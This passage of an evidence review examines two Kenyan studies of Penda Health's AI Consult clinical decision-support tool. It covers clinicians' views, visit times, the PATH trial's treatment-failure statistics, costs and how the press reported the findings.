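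Another possible explanation is that clinicians learned to write notes that avoid alerts, for example by including history details that earlier alerts had flagged as missing. The fall in red responses to treatment plans is harder to explain this way, though fuller notes may have contributed. Penda's changes to the model's instructions are a less likely cause, because red first responses did not become less common in the non-AI group.

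### What clinicians thought of it

In an anonymous survey, all 36 respondents from the AI group said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. They were less enthusiastic about using it, with 58% "somewhat satisfied" and 42% "very satisfied". Only 63% of the group responded, and clinicians who had stopped paying attention to the tool may have been less likely to respond.

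Clinicians' approval of the tool's responses was also a poor guide to whether they acted on them. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians using version 1 gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but the records review found that they usually left their notes unchanged.

The survey's written comments were more critical. Clinicians asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines and for advice limited to drugs available locally. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything. Another said the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management", which is predictable because each call starts a new conversation with the model.

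Obong'o and colleagues heard similar complaints about version 1 from 42 staff at eight clinics. Clinicians said it sometimes suggested drugs that were not available in Kenya or tests that were uncommon at their level of clinic, and that poor connections delayed its responses. Seven participants said they were sceptical at first or feared the tool would replace them, but these concerns eased with training and support from colleagues. PATH researchers chose the participants, which reduced the risk of hearing only from enthusiasts, although two of the paper's authors work for Penda.

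Nine staff members thought version 1 could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved time they would have spent seeking a second opinion, which often meant walking to another room to find a colleague.

In the rollout study, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the non-AI group. If that difference held for every patient, a clinician who saw 20 patients in a shift would need over an hour more. The gap was widest in visits with many calls to the model. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians spent the extra time dealing with alerts.

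The PATH trial found a much smaller difference in visit length. Agweyu and colleagues report a median of 11 minutes in both arms, but consultations in the AI arm were longer by an estimated zero to one minute (p = 0.031). The trial added no incentives to act on alerts, so clinicians may have spent less time on them. The two studies may also have measured visit length differently.

### Whether clinicians come to depend on it

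Regular use could also erode clinicians' skills (deskilling). Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk in their report of the PATH trial, citing research on endoscopists who had worked with AI. The evidence from Penda so far is mostly clinicians' own impressions. Eight of the staff who spoke to Obong'o and colleagues said version 1 helped them learn, and some survey respondents in the rollout study said the same of the automatic version.

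Obong'o and colleagues did not study whether clinicians came to depend on AI Consult, and they note that there is little research on what happens when such a tool is withdrawn. Penda could find out by switching AI Consult off for some experienced users and having physicians examine the same patients independently. If those users still made fewer errors than colleagues who had never used the tool, they would have learned something lasting, whereas more errors would mean the tool had weakened their skills.

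## Patient outcomes and how the findings were received

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better. In the rollout study, 3.8% of respondents in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the non-AI group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.234).

### What the follow-up calls can show

About 60% of patients did not respond to the calls. Response rates were almost identical in the two groups, but the patients who answered may have been doing better or worse than those who didn't.

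The comparison also had too few answers to reliably detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.8%. Judging by the published confidence intervals, it covers about 9,000 patients from the main period. Penda would have needed roughly 24,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Korom and colleagues call the analysis exploratory for these reasons. Other signs of trouble were about as common in both groups. For example, 6.0% of the AI group and 6.2% of the non-AI group made an unplanned return visit to Penda.

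Whether patients seek care elsewhere after a visit can also be a misleading measure of quality. Among patients whose records physicians had rated, 7.9% of those given an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients go elsewhere when they don't get a medicine they believe they need, whether or not they need it. If so, a tool that leads clinicians to prescribe fewer needless antibiotics could improve care even as more patients go to another pharmacy. Another possible explanation is that clinicians give needless antibiotics mostly to people with colds, who recover anyway and have no reason to go elsewhere. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

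### How the PATH trial worked

PATH (2025) announced its trial on 11 March 2025, during the rollout. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Korom and Kiptinness of Penda helped to design it, but three researchers from outside Penda analysed the data, and OpenAI took no part in the design or analysis.

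The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and called again daily if nobody answered. They lost contact with 90 patients, about 1%.

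Two physicians from a panel of six then independently reviewed each reported event. If they could not agree, a third decided. The patients, the callers and the panel did not know which clinicians had the tool.

The trial's panel looked for missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions among events that came to light during follow-up, so a needless antibiotic that caused no trouble would usually not count. This helps explain why treatment failures in the trial were so much rarer than the treatment errors that physicians counted in the rollout study, even though the two sound similar.

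### Treatment failure with and without the tool

Agweyu and colleagues report treatment failure in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). Their main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other:

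- AI arm: 102 / 4,591 = 0.0222
- Control arm: 94 / 4,560 = 0.0206
- Unadjusted odds ratio: 0.0222 / 0.0206 = 1.08

The odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool before adjustment (odds ratio 1.08) and 23% lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77). The interval around the adjusted ratio includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures.

The two ratios can point in opposite directions because the adjusted one accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both clinics:

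| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The combined failure rate is higher with the tool only because most of the patients in that arm attended the clinic with sicker patients.

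The trial's arms were just as uneven at some clinics. Zimmerman, the largest, had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Penda had balanced its groups within each clinic for the rollout, but Agweyu and colleagues don't describe doing this in the trial.

If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates by clinic, so this remains a possible explanation. Adjusting for individual clinicians may also have contributed, because it reduces the influence of a few clinicians with unusually many failures.

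The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model used for this analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the tool.

### Too few patients for a modest benefit

The researchers sized the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The control arm's failure rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the trial's limited precision to fewer failures than expected. The assumption that the tool would halve failures was more doubtful, because clinicians could ignore its advice.

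The trial's results make such a large effect unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the true reduction is 23%, a rough calculation using the trial's assumptions suggests that a study would need at least 40,000 patients to detect it.

Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still. PATH hired two academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how many patients the trial would need to detect a modest reduction in them. They found that it would need more than 100,000, and the trial's leaders decided not to extend it. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and an author of the trial, told NPR the number was about 139,000.

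### Better records but similar prescribing

The same panel of physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which arm each came from, and rated those from the AI arm higher. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high as in the other arm for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan, and all three differences were statistically significant. As in the rollout study, the physicians may have given higher ratings partly because the notes were fuller.

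The trial also measured specific parts of care that depend less on a reviewer's overall impression:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever of at least 38°C who received antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions with a negative test or no test | 24% | 20% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Newly diagnosed adults who started blood pressure treatment | 23.5% | 17.4% |
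| Young children assessed for malnutrition who received the diagnosis | 36% | 38% |

Agweyu and colleagues found no significant effect on antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or on the care of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The fever comparison covers only 315 patients and the antimalarial one 59, so they could easily miss a real improvement. The comparison of new diagnoses of high blood pressure covers more than 5,500 adults, so a small sample is a less likely explanation for that result.

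Clinicians in the AI arm classified fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%, p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, but the figures they report for diagnosed patients are almost equal, at 32 and 33. The difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

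Patients were equally satisfied in both arms. Of the 826 who completed a survey, 95% said that their consultation was the right length.

### Costs and serious adverse events

Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI arm after adjustment (interval $0.04 to $0.25), while the language model cost $0.04 per patient. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs, since the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics hardly changed. The researchers did this analysis after the trial and did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

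The $0.04 figure also leaves out the cost of building the software, training staff and any extra time clinicians spend on alerts. Even if the saving is real, much of it probably goes to the patients and insurers who pay for the drugs, while Penda has to run the tool.

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or went to hospital. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a mistake could be most dangerous.

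### Why patients may not have measurably benefited

Alastair Denniston, an author of the trial, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that most of Penda's patients recover whatever the clinician does. Many illnesses in primary care clear up without treatment, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change few outcomes.

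The two studies' figures support him. Physicians in the rollout study found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, and 2% of control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused all of these failures, fewer than one in 25 errors would have led to a failure. The studies covered different visits, so the comparison is rough. It also leaves out harms that take longer than 14 days to appear, such as antibiotic resistance or the effects of untreated high blood pressure.

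Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good enough to leave little room for improvement. This explanation fits the clinics' high adherence to guidelines, but it is hard to reconcile with so many treatment errors unless most of them were minor. A clinic with weaker care might benefit more from AI Consult, though neither study tested this.

Unlike clinicians in the rollout study, those in the trial had no added incentives to follow alerts, which probably reduced any effect. Physicians who reviewed the trial's visits still rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, so clinicians were not simply ignoring it.

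Control clinicians may also have learned from the tool, which would make the two arms more alike. In the rollout survey, one clinician said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, but it affected only 45 visits.

Earlier use of the tool could matter much more. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the rollout study ended. If the same clinicians took part and were randomly assigned without regard to their earlier group, about half of the control arm had just used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks and been coached on it. Many had probably also used version 1, which Agweyu and colleagues found in use at all 16 clinics in 2024.

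PATH's public summary of the protocol, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), doesn't mention this earlier use, and Agweyu and colleagues don't list it among the trial's limitations. If clinicians kept what they had learned, the trial partly compared current users with former users and would underestimate the benefit of introducing the tool to clinicians who had never had it. Retained learning can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still rated the AI arm's records higher.

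Another possibility is that the tool improved records more than care. A treating health worker may miss information or choose not to write it down, so in their Nigerian study Abaluck and colleagues had physicians examine the same patients independently and also used laboratory results. Neither Penda study did this. The lack of change in antibiotic prescribing and blood pressure care fits this explanation, but it also fits an improvement too small for the trial to detect.

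### Reception of the rollout study

The first reactions focused on the rollout study's setting and size. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, told TIME that medicine needed many more studies of AI in real care. "This is what I was waiting for," he said (Park, 2025, *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*). Ethan Goh, who directs a research network on clinical AI at Stanford, expected the study to inspire similar ones and said its findings would become more credible as other places replicated them.

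Korom told Park that Penda "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". The PATH trial's researchers were still following up patients when the article appeared on 22 July 2025, and half of those patients had seen clinicians without the tool.

The news site iAfrica presented the study in one article as evidence that AI can improve health outcomes, which the follow-up calls did not show. In another article, it correctly reported that patients' outcomes did not differ significantly.

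The study was a preprint, and Agweyu and colleagues still cited it as one in 2026. But in Kenya, Muriuki (2025) wrote in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* that Nature Medicine had published it. The journal's September 2025 issue included a short comment by Mateen, Menon and colleagues (2025), *Trials for LLM-supported clinical decisions in African primary healthcare*, which may have caused the confusion if it was already online by then.

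Muriuki also quoted Girish Mohata, chief executive of the company that supplies Penda's EMR, who cited "75% clinician adoption" without additional workload. But 75% was the share of surveyed users who said the tool substantially improved the care they gave, and clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit.

*AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a review from the University of California, San Francisco, praised Penda's implementation as a blueprint for other health systems but was more cautious about the results. It warned that unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions in errors. High error rates don't necessarily inflate relative reductions like the study's 16% and 13%, but the concern about measurement is more serious because the ratings depended on what clinicians wrote.

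The UCSF review also states that no patients were harmed during the study. However, two patients died, and Korom and colleagues claimed only that the tool's advice had caused no reported harm.

An opinion article in Devex, an international development publication, discussed the study and warned against "premature celebration" of AI in African health care. It criticized announcements made before the evidence is complete.

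### Reception of the trial

Nature Medicine published the trial on 26 June 2026. The headline from NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, whose researchers worked on the trial, was about better clinical decisions, a secondary outcome. But the text below it also gave the main result, and Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". Co-author Richard Riley said that such trials help set realistic expectations and that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries.

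NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and NPR didn't mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The Birmingham announcement gave only the unadjusted rates. NPR's readers could therefore think the tool probably helped, while readers of the announcement could think it did nothing or made care slightly worse.

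Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford who was not involved, told NPR that the trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continued oversight. Mateen expects tools like AI Consult to have an "important incremental effect" and is working to introduce this one in other countries. The trial neither demonstrated nor ruled out such an effect on patients. NPR disclosed that the Gates Foundation, which funded the trial, also supports its global health reporting.

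Agweyu and colleagues describe the trial's tool, AI Consult 2.0, as almost identical to the one in the rollout study, which Korom and colleagues also call the second version. Both ran on GPT-4o, although the trial used the May 2025 release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (October 2026) wrongly called the trial's tool a "separate" system. The trial's result is therefore directly relevant to the tool that OpenAI presented in its 2025 announcement as part of an "early template" for supporting clinicians.

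EconoTimes discussed both studies alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched in April 2026 and offers free to verified medical professionals in the United States. The article includes no response from OpenAI to the trial. Before the launch, physician advisers reviewed 6,924 conversations with the product, and OpenAI said they rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. That review, like the ratings in the rollout study, did not measure patient outcomes.
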